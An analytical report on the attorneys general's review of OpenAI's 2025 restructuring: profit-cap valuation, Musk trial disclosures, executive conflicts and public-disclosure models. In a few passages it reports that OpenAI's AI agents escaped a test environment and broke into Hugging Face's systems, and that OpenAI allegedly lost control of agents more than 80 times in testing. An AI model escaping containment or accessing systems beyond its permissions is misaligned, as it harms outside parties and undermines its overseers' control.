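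Even if OpenAI is right, its argument shows only that the nonprofit was no worse off. Removing the caps would also have benefited the investors, who could not have removed them without the nonprofit's agreement. A seller in that position would normally ask for a share of the buyers' gain. Suppose the change raised the nonprofit's expected wealth by $10 billion and the investors' by $200 billion. The nonprofit would have gained, but an independent appraiser might still call the price too low.

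### Other yardsticks

Critics, investors and rivals have produced several other figures that people compare with the $130 billion stake. They measure different things.

| Yardstick | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen's control premium, September 2024 | At least $30 billion | The extra amount a buyer would pay to control the company |
| Musk's bid, February 2025 | $97.4 billion | What one rival offered for the nonprofit's assets, including control |
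| Public Citizen's formula, September 2025 | No total, but possibly more than $100 billion | The difference in the company's value with and without the caps |
| Investors' price at closing, October 2025 | $130 billion for 26% | What the new shares were worth, rather than what the nonprofit gave up |

The nonprofit received more than Musk had offered and kept control, but OpenAI's value had risen a great deal since his bid. When he bid, OpenAI's last completed funding round valued it at $157 billion, and it was reportedly discussing a new one at $340 billion. If the bid had grown in line with the company's value, it would have reached about $310 billion by October measured from the first valuation, or $143 billion measured from the second. Both figures exceed the $130 billion the nonprofit received, but they include a payment for control, which it did not sell.

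OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the bid as a sham, citing a report that Musk would drop it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. An offer with such a condition is poor evidence of market price. Bonta could still have asked how Musk's group arrived at its figure, since the investors were presumably prepared to explain how they had valued the same assets.

Public Citizen's control premium has a similar problem, because the group estimated the price of a full transfer of control and the final deal transferred only part of it. The group argued in 2024 that the premium should be higher than usual because the new owners would redirect the business toward profit. Its later formula accounts for the caps directly and closely matches the worked example. Investors in the example could expect an average of $550 billion under the caps and $1.45 trillion if they owned everything. The $900 billion difference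 equals the average value of the nonprofit's old claim. The match holds only if removing the caps attracts no new investment.

Prices from funding rounds are the most reliable figures available, since investors paid them. But investors in 2025 expected the profit caps to be removed, so the $500 billion price already reflected the disputed value of removing them. Public Citizen noted that OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion in less than two years. New products and rapid growth explain part of the rise, but nobody has published an estimate of how much came from the expected restructuring.

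Later prices don't show whether the nonprofit received fair value, either. KTVU's *Live updates* on the Musk trial put the company's value at $852 billion in 2026, and Not For Private Gain estimated that September that the nonprofit's stake was worth close to $200 billion. The stake had gained about $70 billion, but the nonprofit's old claim might have gained more. At the $852 billion valuation, the old claim would have been worth $580 billion if the caps totaled $272 billion, but it would have paid nothing if they totaled $1 trillion.

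Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* summarizes Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. In the simple model, with caps totaling $272 billion, the nonprofit's old claim is worth more than half the company once the company's value exceeds $544 billion. His figure is therefore plausible if that estimate of the caps is roughly right, but hard to defend if the true total was several times higher and enormous success was unlikely.

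At the trial, Musk sought as much as $134 billion in damages for the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury concluded that he had sued too late, a finding that did not depend on whether the nonprofit had received a fair price.

### Whether anyone made an appraisal

Outsiders can't check Aguilar and Bracy's claim that no independent appraiser confirmed fair value, because Moelis's work for Jennings is apparently unpublished.

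Moelis may have made no appraisal. The Delaware Department of Justice described the bank's task so broadly that it could have meant checking OpenAI's figures or studying the new share structure. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the bank's analysts also supported the state in the talks, and a negotiator can use financial advice without a formal valuation.

Alternatively, Moelis may have made an appraisal that Jennings kept private. That would fit the plan for an independent valuation that Bloomberg Tax relayed in May 2025, although the plan may have changed before she hired the bank. It's also hard to see how her office could have judged a 26% stake without some estimate of what the nonprofit was giving up.

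Moelis may also have given only a fairness opinion. The California Attorney General used the standard wording of such opinions in paragraph 22 of the memorandum, but that wording could come from an opinion written for OpenAI. OpenAI says on its website that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Those advisers worked for a party to the deal, so even a complete valuation from them would not count as an independent appraisal.

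Moelis probably did some valuation work, but the evidence doesn't show whether it produced a single figure, a range or a short letter. The difference matters because the asset's value is so uncertain. In the worked example, the expected value of the old claim rises from $90 billion to $900 billion as the assumed chance of great success rises from 1% to 10%. A bank writing a fairness opinion could have endorsed the deal by choosing cautious assumptions.

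Jennings could clear up much of this by publishing Moelis's engagement letter, the contract that sets out what the bank agreed to deliver, with any confidential details about OpenAI removed. The letter would show whether she asked for a valuation, but she would also have to say whether the bank completed one and what it concluded.

### What a published analysis would have had to reveal

A useful analysis would have needed the total of the caps in October 2025, the rate at which they were due to rise, a discount rate, and a range of future values for the company, with a probability and a date for each. To value the new terms, the appraiser would have had to give the warrant's set price and number of shares, and the expected dilution of the 26% stake. The appraiser would also have had to estimate how much the caps had reduced investment and what the nonprofit's lost control was worth, which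 are harder to judge.

The total of the caps would probably have been the easiest of these to publish, because the caps no longer exist and a single total would not expose any one investor's contract. Outsiders could have used it to calculate the company value at which the old claim became worth more than the shares. The warrant's terms should also become easier to disclose if OpenAI sells shares to the public, since buyers will want to know how many more shares the nonprofit might receive. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that the company had submitted its draft prospectus confidentially.

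OpenAI had a stronger reason to keep its financial projections private, because competitors could use them. An appraiser could have withheld the details but published results for several probabilities of success, as in the table above, and stated which probability the officials had relied on. Outsiders still could not have proved that 26% was the right share, but they could have seen whether the two attorneys general accepted it because they thought enormous profits were very unlikely, thought the caps were holding the company back, or gave OpenAI credit for its promises on safety and control.

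## What later lawsuits, records requests and filings revealed

In the thirteen months after the deal closed, the public learned a good deal about OpenAI's old profit caps and its executives' private investments, but almost none of it came from the two attorneys general. Such a disclosure shows that the confidential review missed something only if the fact existed before October 28, 2025, and Jennings and Bonta did not have it. It is usually easy to check when a fact arose, but harder to check whether the attorneys general had it, because neither office has published a list of what OpenAI gave it.

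### The Musk trial

Most of the new information came from Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. CP24 (2026) reported that Musk had dropped his claim to damages for himself but still sought billions of dollars for OpenAI's charitable arm. According to KTVU, the jurors found in May that he had sued too late, and he planned to appeal. The verdict did not settle whether the restructuring had harmed the charity.

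No exhibit or testimony about the negotiations with the attorneys general appears to have become public. Musk's case was mainly about the founders' early promises and OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft up to 2023, so his lawyers had little need for the states' files.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that the foundation owed its wealth partly to a restructuring that both attorneys general had approved, California Insider reported. One of the lawyers, Sarah Eddy, told the jury in her closing argument that the foundation operated under the oversight of "not 1 but 2 state attorneys general". The jurors had no published findings to show them how closely the two offices had examined the deal.

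Some of the testimony helped OpenAI's case for the recapitalization. Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman why the nonprofit had gone so long without full-time employees. According to the Daily Journal, Altman answered that its main funding was equity it could not easily sell, and that it had been unable to make grants "until very recently". The recapitalization replaced the nonprofit's claim on distant profits with ordinary shares, which are easier to turn into grants.

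Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety and security committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had caused other delays by requesting more information. Not For Private Gain welcomed this in its September 2026 update but noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew when or why the committee had done so. Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers.

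In his testimony, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objected that this ignored the nonprofit's oversight duties under the two agreements. If someone had asked Taylor the same question at a hearing in October 2025, the officials could still have requested dedicated oversight staff.

### A figure for the profit caps

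David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert for Musk that under OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft, the company needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors up to their limits (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Outsiders had been missing this figure, though Levine's estimate of $272 billion was very close.

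Microsoft's returns were capped at $92 billion. The nonprofit also had a capped stake, worth at most $6.08 billion, or 100 times a contribution valued at $60.8 million. Schizer complained that this was only about 2.2% of the $275 billion total. That percentage understates the nonprofit's position, because the nonprofit was also due whatever remained after the $275 billion. But Schizer added that the investors' caps were to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would reduce that remainder.

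An outsider can use these figures to redo the comparison of the nonprofit's old claim with its new shares, including the yearly increases. The other holders were owed up to about $269 billion in total. If OpenAI had paid out its full $500 billion value under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received about $231 billion, compared with the $130 billion stake it got. It would have received about $177 billion after one 20% increase in the other holders' limits, and about $113 billion after two. On this simple test, whether the exchange was fair depends on how many increases had taken effect.

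The calculation leaves out inflation adjustments and any claims from investors who joined after 2023, both of which would lower the nonprofit's old claim. It also leaves out future growth, which could raise the claim or fail to keep pace with the rising limits. For example, once the limits reached $323 billion, the next increase would have added about $65 billion to what others were owed, so OpenAI's value would have had to rise by that much to keep the nonprofit's remainder steady.

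The 2023 terms existed long before the review, and Moelis could hardly have valued the old claim without them, so there is little reason to think the officials overlooked the caps. Neither office has confirmed having the total, however. The disclosure is more useful for judging whether the figure needed to be secret. A witness gave it in open court about six months after the deal closed, which suggests that Jennings or Bonta could have published it in October 2025 with little harm to OpenAI.

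The trial also nearly became an inquiry into Musk's $97.4 billion bid. His lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which inadvertently allowed wide-ranging evidence about the offer, according to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026).

### The executives' outside investments

On May 12, Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, a company trying to build a fusion power plant. Altman also held $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-aging drugs.

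Helion has no revenue, and private investors have valued it at $5.4 billion. At that valuation, Altman's stake would be nearly a third of the company. A large order from OpenAI could make that stake more valuable. Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal. In 2024, the two companies signed an agreement on future energy supplies. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026, when the companies were exploring a larger deal.

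The questions about Reddit were similar. Molo said Altman had an obvious conflict in leading negotiations for Reddit's content partnership with OpenAI in May 2024. Altman replied that others had been in the room and that OpenAI's board was to approve the final terms. Securities filings had put his Reddit holdings at more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public that year. Jennings's and Bonta's staff could therefore have found at least this interest without OpenAI's help.

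Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI but confirmed that he has an indirect interest through the startup investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed a stake in the company worth almost $30 billion, according to the Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). He also held shares in two startups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Musk's lawyers argued that these ties may have compromised Brockman's independence from Altman.

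Brockman's stake bears more directly on the recapitalization than Altman's holdings do, since people who owned part of OpenAI could gain when the caps ended. His $30 billion stake is about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation, and the same percentage would have been worth roughly $18 billion when the deal closed. Employees often own shares in their company, and a large stake doesn't prove that the nonprofit received too little. But the public learned the size of Brockman's stake six months after the deal closed, while Maryland published its report on CareFirst executives' pay before it decided.

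The two states' agreements address conflicts of interest in general by requiring that a majority of PBC directors be independent and that there be a conflict-of-interest policy. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not disclosed the details of that policy or the members of the three committees that independent directors are supposed to fill. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the officials knew about the executives' investments when they drafted these terms.

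On the day Molo showed the list in court, ten Republican attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, asking it to examine OpenAI's documents before any stock offering. The week before, a House committee had asked Altman for information on OpenAI's conflict policies.

### The Cerebras contract

The disclosure closest in time to the review concerned OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras Systems. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing power over three years for more than $10 billion. The coalition's *OpenAI Report Card* values the contract at $20 billion and dates it to about two months after the California memorandum. Neither account explains the difference.

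Altman, Brockman and OpenAI board member Adam D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras. Altman's were worth $3.2 million, a tiny part of his investments. In late May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI called the arrangement self-dealing and asked Bonta to investigate it, including whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras had disclosed the ties in its stock offering papers. Cerebras's website also listed the three men as investors, along with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

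The contract did not yet exist, so the officials could not have reviewed it, but they could have known about the shareholdings, and perhaps about negotiations with Cerebras if those had begun by October. The coalition's legal argument is uncertain because California's self-dealing statute covers transactions to which the charity is a party. If the PBC signed the contract, the coalition would have to persuade a court to treat the purchase as the nonprofit's own.

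A stronger objection is that, under the memorandum, Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having disclosed every fact material to the review. If OpenAI was already negotiating a contract worth at least $10 billion with a company its directors partly owned, he might reasonably have wanted to know before he signed. Whether those negotiations would count as "material" to an exchange of shares is debatable.

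| Disclosure | Did it exist before October 28, 2025? | Are the officials known to have had it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the 2023 profit caps | Yes | No confirmation, but a valuation would have needed it |
| Altman's outside stakes | At least some did; the listed values date from December 31, 2025 | No confirmation; his Reddit holdings were in public filings |
| Brockman's stake in OpenAI | Probably, at a lower value | No confirmation |
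| Brockman's share of Altman's family fund | Unclear | No confirmation |
| Cerebras contract | No, though talks may have begun | No; the coalition asked Bonta to investigate |
| The safety committee's two formal delays | Unclear | No confirmation |

### Records requests

A person can request the review files under the California Public Records Act or Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. Both laws presume that government records are open but have exemptions that closely fit this review.

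California exempts records of the attorney general's investigations from public disclosure. In *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993), the state's supreme court held that this protection continues after an investigation ends. A separate exemption covers records of pending litigation to which the agency is a party, but it ends when the case ends. A privilege in the state's Evidence Code protects trade secrets unless it would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. The office can also withhold a record if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure.

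Delaware's exemptions are broader in some respects. They cover investigatory files compiled for civil or criminal law enforcement, trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information from outsiders. The litigation exemption extends to "potential" lawsuits. Because Jennings can still sue if OpenAI breaks its promises, her office could argue that litigation remains possible for as long as the agreement lasts.

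The coalition made the only reported request for OpenAI records. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026 that Bonta's office had responded by confirming an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. They did not list the documents the coalition had requested or describe any it received. No similar request to Jennings appears to have been reported, and no one appears to have sued either office over the records.

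The answer gave the coalition more information than the office would give in 2025, when it refused to confirm or deny that it was investigating. The subject of the investigation is unclear, but it was probably not the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI disclosed its role only the day before Aguilar and Bracy published their article, and Bonta opened his investigation of the attack in September, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

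The office may have meant its continuing supervision of the nonprofit or the Cerebras complaint. If California took part, it could instead have meant the inquiry by 42 attorneys general into user safety, data practices and child protection, which *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) described in June. An investigation of children's use of ChatGPT would be a poor reason to withhold a valuation of the profit caps. But under *Williams*, the office might be able to withhold that valuation even if no investigation is still open.

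Narrower records requests might have a better chance. OpenAI's notices from October 2025 may belong in the charity's public file, which has its own rules. A state's contract with a bank is also harder to describe as investigatory than the bank's analysis. Even a successful request can produce records too late to matter, as happened when reporters obtained North Carolina's records on Mission Health long after the sale.

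### The stock offering and the missing mission report

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed papers for a stock offering. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," it said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Confidential filing lets a company discuss a draft with the Securities and Exchange Commission before investors see it. Under the usual rules, the company must make its papers public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

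The public may not be able to read OpenAI's prospectus until well into 2027, more than a year after the attorneys general announced their decisions. Brockman expected OpenAI to be ready for an IPO that year, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts the offering in the first half of the year.

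A prospectus normally describes each class of shares, outstanding warrants, major shareholders and significant dealings with directors and executives. OpenAI's could finally reveal how many shares the nonprofit might receive under its warrant. Investors have less need to know what the nonprofit gave up in 2025, since the old caps no longer affect what their shares will earn. Aguilar and Bracy also warned that the commission had proposed less disclosure for the most highly valued offerings.

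The PBC's first annual report on its mission could fill other gaps, but the company does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, more than a year after closing. Not For Private Gain had listed eight questions for the report to answer. Three concern what happened after the deal: how the safety committee has used its powers, what staff and money it has, and how the company informed the committee about safety incidents.

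Officials could have asked the other five before they signed:

- which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions
- how directors who serve on both boards handle their divided loyalties, and whether the nonprofit has its own lawyer
- how OpenAI would carry out its promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI and assist it instead
- whether the nonprofit's control and its committee's contractual rights would survive a stock offering
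- how the PBC's board decides that a director is independent

Jennings and Bonta may have received good answers to all five questions in private. The committee's approval right and the directors' special duty both depend on the undefined phrase in the first question, which a reader of a draft agreement could have noticed. This is the clearest example of something public comment might have improved, although according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI could still resolve the question by publishing the contract with the committee.

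*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The coalition called this a retreat from safety, while Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant with its promise to keep the mission unchanged. The officials already had the current wording in the agreements. A published explanation could have shown whether they thought the missing word mattered, given that they had added separate safety duties.

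### What the 2026 investigations add

Bonta later sued the nonprofit and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the charity law under which he had reviewed the restructuring. One allegation that does bear on that review is that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

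In October 2025 Bonta said he was relying solely on OpenAI's information and promises. The company may have been more forthcoming then, because it wanted his agreement and faced a financing deadline. But if the allegation is true, he could not assume that OpenAI would volunteer information later, even though the memorandum provided for regular meetings.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Its introduction doesn't say when these incidents happened. If some happened before the deal and OpenAI left them out of its submissions, Bonta might have grounds to argue that his promise not to object no longer held. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in November that Delaware had served its own investigative subpoena. The subpoena shows that Jennings's office was still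 watching OpenAI a year later, but it has not made Moelis's analysis or any other part of the 2025 file public.

### How these channels compare with a hearing

| Channel | Timing | Scope | Main cost | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Before the decision | Whatever the official chooses to examine | Staff and expert time; possible delay | The reviewing official |
| Musk's lawsuit | About six months after closing | Evidence relevant to Musk's claims | Large legal bills for both sides | The parties and the judge |
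| Records request | At any time, with an uncertain wait | Existing documents, minus exemptions | Low, unless the requester sues | The office that did the review, subject to a court |
| Stock-offering papers | Probably 2027 | Facts that matter to investors | Paid by the company | The company, under federal rules |
| Annual mission report | After a year of operation | Progress toward the mission | Paid by the company | The company, under its agreements with the states |
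| State enforcement | After a suspected violation | Facts relevant to that violation | Public money | The attorney general |

The lawsuit revealed the most. Musk's lawyers could demand documents and question Altman under oath, which many hearings don't allow. A public meeting with three-minute speeches would probably not have produced a list of Altman's nine investments or the total of the profit caps, though a formal hearing like the one Premera faced might have. Bonta could also have demanded the list himself and published the parts that mattered.

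But a private lawsuit depends on the plaintiff's money, motives and choice of claims. If Musk had settled before the trial, Altman's and Brockman's investments might have stayed largely private. He also had no reason to ask about terms that mattered to the public but did not help his case, such as the warrant or the committee's contract.

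## Ways to combine negotiation with public disclosure

A government can negotiate in private and still publish the terms before they become final. American antitrust agencies have settled cases against large companies this way for decades, so there is evidence of what publishing the terms first achieves and how long it takes.

### How the Tunney Act works

In 1971 the Justice Department let the conglomerate ITT keep an insurance company it had bought, provided it sold several smaller businesses. The department published the terms but not its reasons. ITT had also offered to help pay for the Republican Party's 1972 convention, and although nobody proved a bargain, Congress responded with the Tunney Act of 1974. The act covers the department's consent decrees, which are antitrust settlements that a judge turns into court orders. It works in five steps:

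1. The department and the company negotiate in private and agree on terms.
2. The department files the proposed decree in court with a competitive impact statement. The statement explains the alleged violation, the remedy and its expected effects, and any alternatives the department "actually considered". The department publishes both documents in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
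3. The company discloses its contacts with federal officials about the settlement, apart from those between its lawyers in the case and the Justice Department.
4. Anyone may comment for 60 days. The department must publish the comments and answer them, and it can withdraw from the settlement after reading them.
5. A judge decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. The judge may hear witnesses and let outsiders take part, but does not have to.

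The process rarely delays a merger. *The Consent Decree Approval Process* (Collins, 2026) explains that the judge usually signs an interim order within days, binding the companies to the proposed terms, and the department then lets them close the deal while the public is still commenting.

### How often it changes the result

According to Collins, most proposed decrees draw no comments. But the public sent about 600 comments on the 1982 decree that settled the government's case against AT&T, and more than 30,000 on a Microsoft settlement twenty years later.

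Judges almost never reject a decree under the Tunney Act. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes that no settlement has ever been blocked under the act. In The Sling's *No, The Tunney Act Won’t Save Democracy*, the law professor Darren Bush counts one rejection, in a 2012 case about collusive bidding in which the judge thought the government had settled for "nuisance value". Another judge refused to enter an earlier Microsoft decree in 1995, but an appeals court reversed the refusal.

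Counting the decrees that judges reject may be the wrong way to measure the effect of their scrutiny. Anderson (2007) points out in *Mocking the Public Interest* that judges refused to enter some decrees, including AT&T's and one with the telephone company GTE in 1984, until the parties changed them. He also argues that the prospect of a judge's scrutiny deters officials from offering lenient deals to well-connected companies. He may be right, but this is hard to test because nobody sees the deals that officials decided not to offer.

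Courts have practical reasons for deferring to the department. When the parties settle before trial, the judge has heard no evidence, and a thorough inquiry could turn into the trial the parties settled to avoid. In the 1990s a federal appeals court told judges to approve nearly any decree that did not make a "mockery of judicial power". Congress amended the act in 2004 to restore more meaningful review, but Bush thinks the courts largely ignored the change.

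### The Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper settlement

A recent dispute tested the act much harder than usual. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from paying $14 billion for Juniper Networks, a rival maker of wireless networks for large organizations. The two sides settled on June 27, less than two weeks before trial. HPE agreed to sell a small business called Instant On and to license some of Juniper's software. It closed the purchase on July 2, eight days before the settlement appeared in the Federal Register, MLex reported.

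Twenty attorneys general, including Bonta and Jennings, filed a comment opposing the settlement. The department and HPE then amended it. They clarified what HPE had to sell and license, let the buyer of the license extend certain contracts, and removed a limit on how many Juniper employees that buyer could hire. These changes were useful but left the settlement's basic terms the same.

Bonta and 12 other attorneys general also asked to join the case, and the judge agreed. They spent almost three months collecting documents and testimony. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) describes what they found. The department's antitrust lawyers had rejected HPE's offers as inadequate and asked for the sale of a much larger part of Juniper. HPE, which had hired lobbyists with ties to the administration, then bypassed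 the lawyers and went to senior officials, who settled within weeks. By one estimate, Instant On had 0.1% of the market in question.

HPE had sent the department a draft of the competitive impact statement. A senior antitrust official testified that the department changed little in the draft except to remove a promise not to raise prices.

The public documents left out important facts. HPE did not disclose a lobbyist's conversations with Justice Department officials, or its own contacts with the CIA and the Defense Department. The Justice Department named a trial as the only alternative it considered, although it had also weighed the larger sale, the price promise and an HPE plan to invest in American jobs and factories.

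Judge Casey Pitts nevertheless approved the settlement on August 12, 2026. He had little doubt that the merger might reduce competition. But he could not block it himself, and if he rejected the settlement, the department might lose at trial or drop the case and get nothing. He also found that the missing disclosures had done no lasting harm, because the states had uncovered the facts.

In The Sling's *The Fatally Flawed HPE-Juniper Decision*, Bush objects that this reasoning would let a judge approve almost any settlement, since even a tiny concession is better than nothing. He also argues that exposing a flawed process does not repair its result. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Relitigating the HPE-Juniper Merger Risks Judicial Overreach* (2025) had warned of the opposite danger, that reopening a settled case makes it harder for the department to settle others. The Daily Journal's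 *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that legal experts asked after the ruling whether the act still had any practical effect.

Assessing the OpenAI agreements raises the same problem Pitts faced. Jennings and Bonta had no veto, so a fair assessment has to compare their agreements with what the two states would probably have won in court. Only the two offices know how they judged their chances.

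The case is also awkward for Bonta. He asked to join it on October 14, 2025, the day after OpenAI completed its notice to his office and 13 days before his office signed the California memorandum. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* (California Attorney General, 2026), he said he was proud to have "stood up for government transparency" and shed light on the settlement process, but his own office had published no comparable account of its talks with OpenAI.

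There is no known evidence that anyone overruled Bonta's or Jennings's staff, so the OpenAI review is less suspicious than the antitrust case. But outsiders would not have learned that senior officials had overruled the antitrust lawyers if the states had been unable to demand federal documents.

Pitts considered HPE's investment plan irrelevant to the public interest in the case because it was unrelated to the market for wireless networks. OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California raises a similar question. If Bonta had needed to justify each term in writing, he would have had to explain how that promise helped the charity.

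### A shorter version without a judge

The Federal Trade Commission, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, follows its own rules modeled on the Tunney Act. It provisionally accepts a settlement, publishes it with an explanation called an Analysis to Aid Public Comment, and takes comments for 30 days. Its staff respond to the comments, and the commission then decides whether to make the settlement final. As in Justice Department settlements, the companies can close their deal before that decision.

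| | Justice Department | Federal Trade Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Published explanation | Competitive impact statement | Analysis to Aid Public Comment |
| Time for comments | 60 days | 30 days |
| Who makes the settlement final | A federal judge | The commission |
| Can the merger close first? | Yes, once the judge signs an interim order | Yes, once the commission provisionally accepts the settlement |

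The weakness of the commission's procedure is that the agency that negotiated the settlement also reviews it. That would also have made the procedure easier for the two attorneys general to copy, because they had not sued OpenAI and so had no judge to review their agreements. They could have published the terms as provisional and invited comments without a new law.

The agreements would have needed different wording to allow for public comment. The California memorandum took effect when both sides signed it, and under paragraph 27 neither can end it without the other's written consent. A provisional version would have let Attorney General Bonta withdraw or ask for changes after reading the comments, as the Justice Department can.

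### Four tools for a case like OpenAI's

The delays in this table are rough estimates. They assume that officials need two weeks to answer comments.

| Tool | Argument for confidentiality that it answers | Argument that it does not answer | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on draft terms | Companies need to make and withdraw offers in private | A company may save concessions for after the comments; rivals may flood the record | About 6 weeks with a 30-day period, 10 or 11 with 60 days |
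| Redacted financial analysis | Competitors could exploit projections and investors' contracts | Opponents could use a low valuation in court | 1 to 3 weeks, or none if the work overlaps with the talks |
| Written findings | Officials need secrecy while they gather evidence | Findings could help the company's lawyers in a later dispute | A few days if staff write them during the talks |
| Release of the file after a year | Early publication could disrupt talks and expose current business plans | Officials and companies may write less frankly if they expect publication | None |

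A comment period would have been the hardest of these to fit in before SoftBank's year-end deadline. If a draft had been published on October 27, a 30-day period would have allowed a decision around December 10, but a 60-day period would have delayed it until about January 9.

He could also have followed antitrust practice and let the deal close before public comment. That works for a merger when the company can still sell a business afterwards. But OpenAI's investors were receiving shares in fixed proportions. The states could have reserved the right to demand more shares for the nonprofit if comments or an appraisal showed it had received too little, but new investors might then have paid less or waited.

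Public comments would probably have improved the wording of OpenAI's promises more than the size of the nonprofit's stake. HPE's settlement changed in much the same way. In OpenAI's case, a reader could have asked for a definition of "safety and security" but, without figures, could have said little about whether a 26% stake was enough.

#### What to redact

Regulators in Maryland and Washington published experts' reports on CareFirst and Premera months before they decided. For a company with more sensitive plans, officials need a rule about what to black out. In the HPE case, Pitts's rule was that he would not keep secret anything he had cited in his decision, though the parties could still ask him to seal the rest.

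In OpenAI's case, this rule would have kept investors' individual contracts and detailed revenue forecasts confidential but made public any total or probability the officials relied on. If a crucial figure really was a trade secret, the officials would have had to publish a range instead or explain why even a range would do harm.

The attorneys general could also have listed the documents they withheld. In the HPE case, the Justice Department kept many internal emails secret but gave the states a log that described them in general terms. Pitts used the log to establish when officials had discussed the settlement. A similar log would have shown whether OpenAI gave California a valuation and, if so, who wrote it and when.

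#### Findings and old offers

The competitive impact statement is a reasonable model for findings. Justice Department staff write it and file it with the proposed decree, so it need not delay a settlement. Given the HPE case, the officials should write the findings themselves as a precaution.

Whether findings should describe rejected offers is a harder question. Pitts held that the "alternatives" a department must disclose include proposals it considered but the company refused. Disclosing them showed how far the HPE settlement fell short of what the antitrust lawyers had wanted. But a company may make fewer offers if it expects the ones it abandons to become public. The two states could have disclosed what they had asked for and kept OpenAI's offers secret. Readers would have learned whether Jennings or Bonta ever sought more than 26%, and OpenAI's lawyers could still have suggested ideas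 freely.

#### Releasing the file later

Later release adds the least delay but also prevents the fewest mistakes. By the time the states had uncovered the history of the HPE settlement, the merger was more than six months old, and Pitts had already refused to order the two companies to stop combining their businesses. Releasing OpenAI's file in October 2026 would also have been too late to change the exchange easily, but it could still have informed investors before the stock offering and helped the next attorney general who reviews such a deal. Litigation would have been the main obstacle, since the states might have wanted to wait until Musk's appeals ended.

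### What the memorandum requires from now on

Paragraphs 17 to 20 of the memorandum give the California Attorney General four continuing sources of information, only one of which has to be public.

Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish an annual report on its mission. The PBC writes the report itself, and the paragraph doesn't list topics or require an outside check. The PBC could comply by describing its successes and leaving out disagreements with the nonprofit's safety committee.

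Paragraph 18 covers the regular private meetings with the attorney general's office. OpenAI must agree on an agenda with the office beforehand and provide timely information about its operations. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain wrote that nothing about the frequency or content of these meetings was public. The office could publish the dates and agendas without revealing what anyone said.

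Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, or otherwise materially reduces the rights of its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

This list is shorter than the list of actions that need the nonprofit's approval. Under paragraph 7, for example, the PBC needs that approval to sell material assets. If such a sale did not also change control of the company, paragraph 19 would not require the nonprofit to tell the attorney general about it.

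A stock offering is not on the list either, so OpenAI would owe notice only if the offering involved one of the four changes, such as new share classes that weakened the Class N rights. Not For Private Gain calls for the nonprofit to publish its written approval if the offering involves any of the actions in paragraph 7, but the memorandum does not require this.

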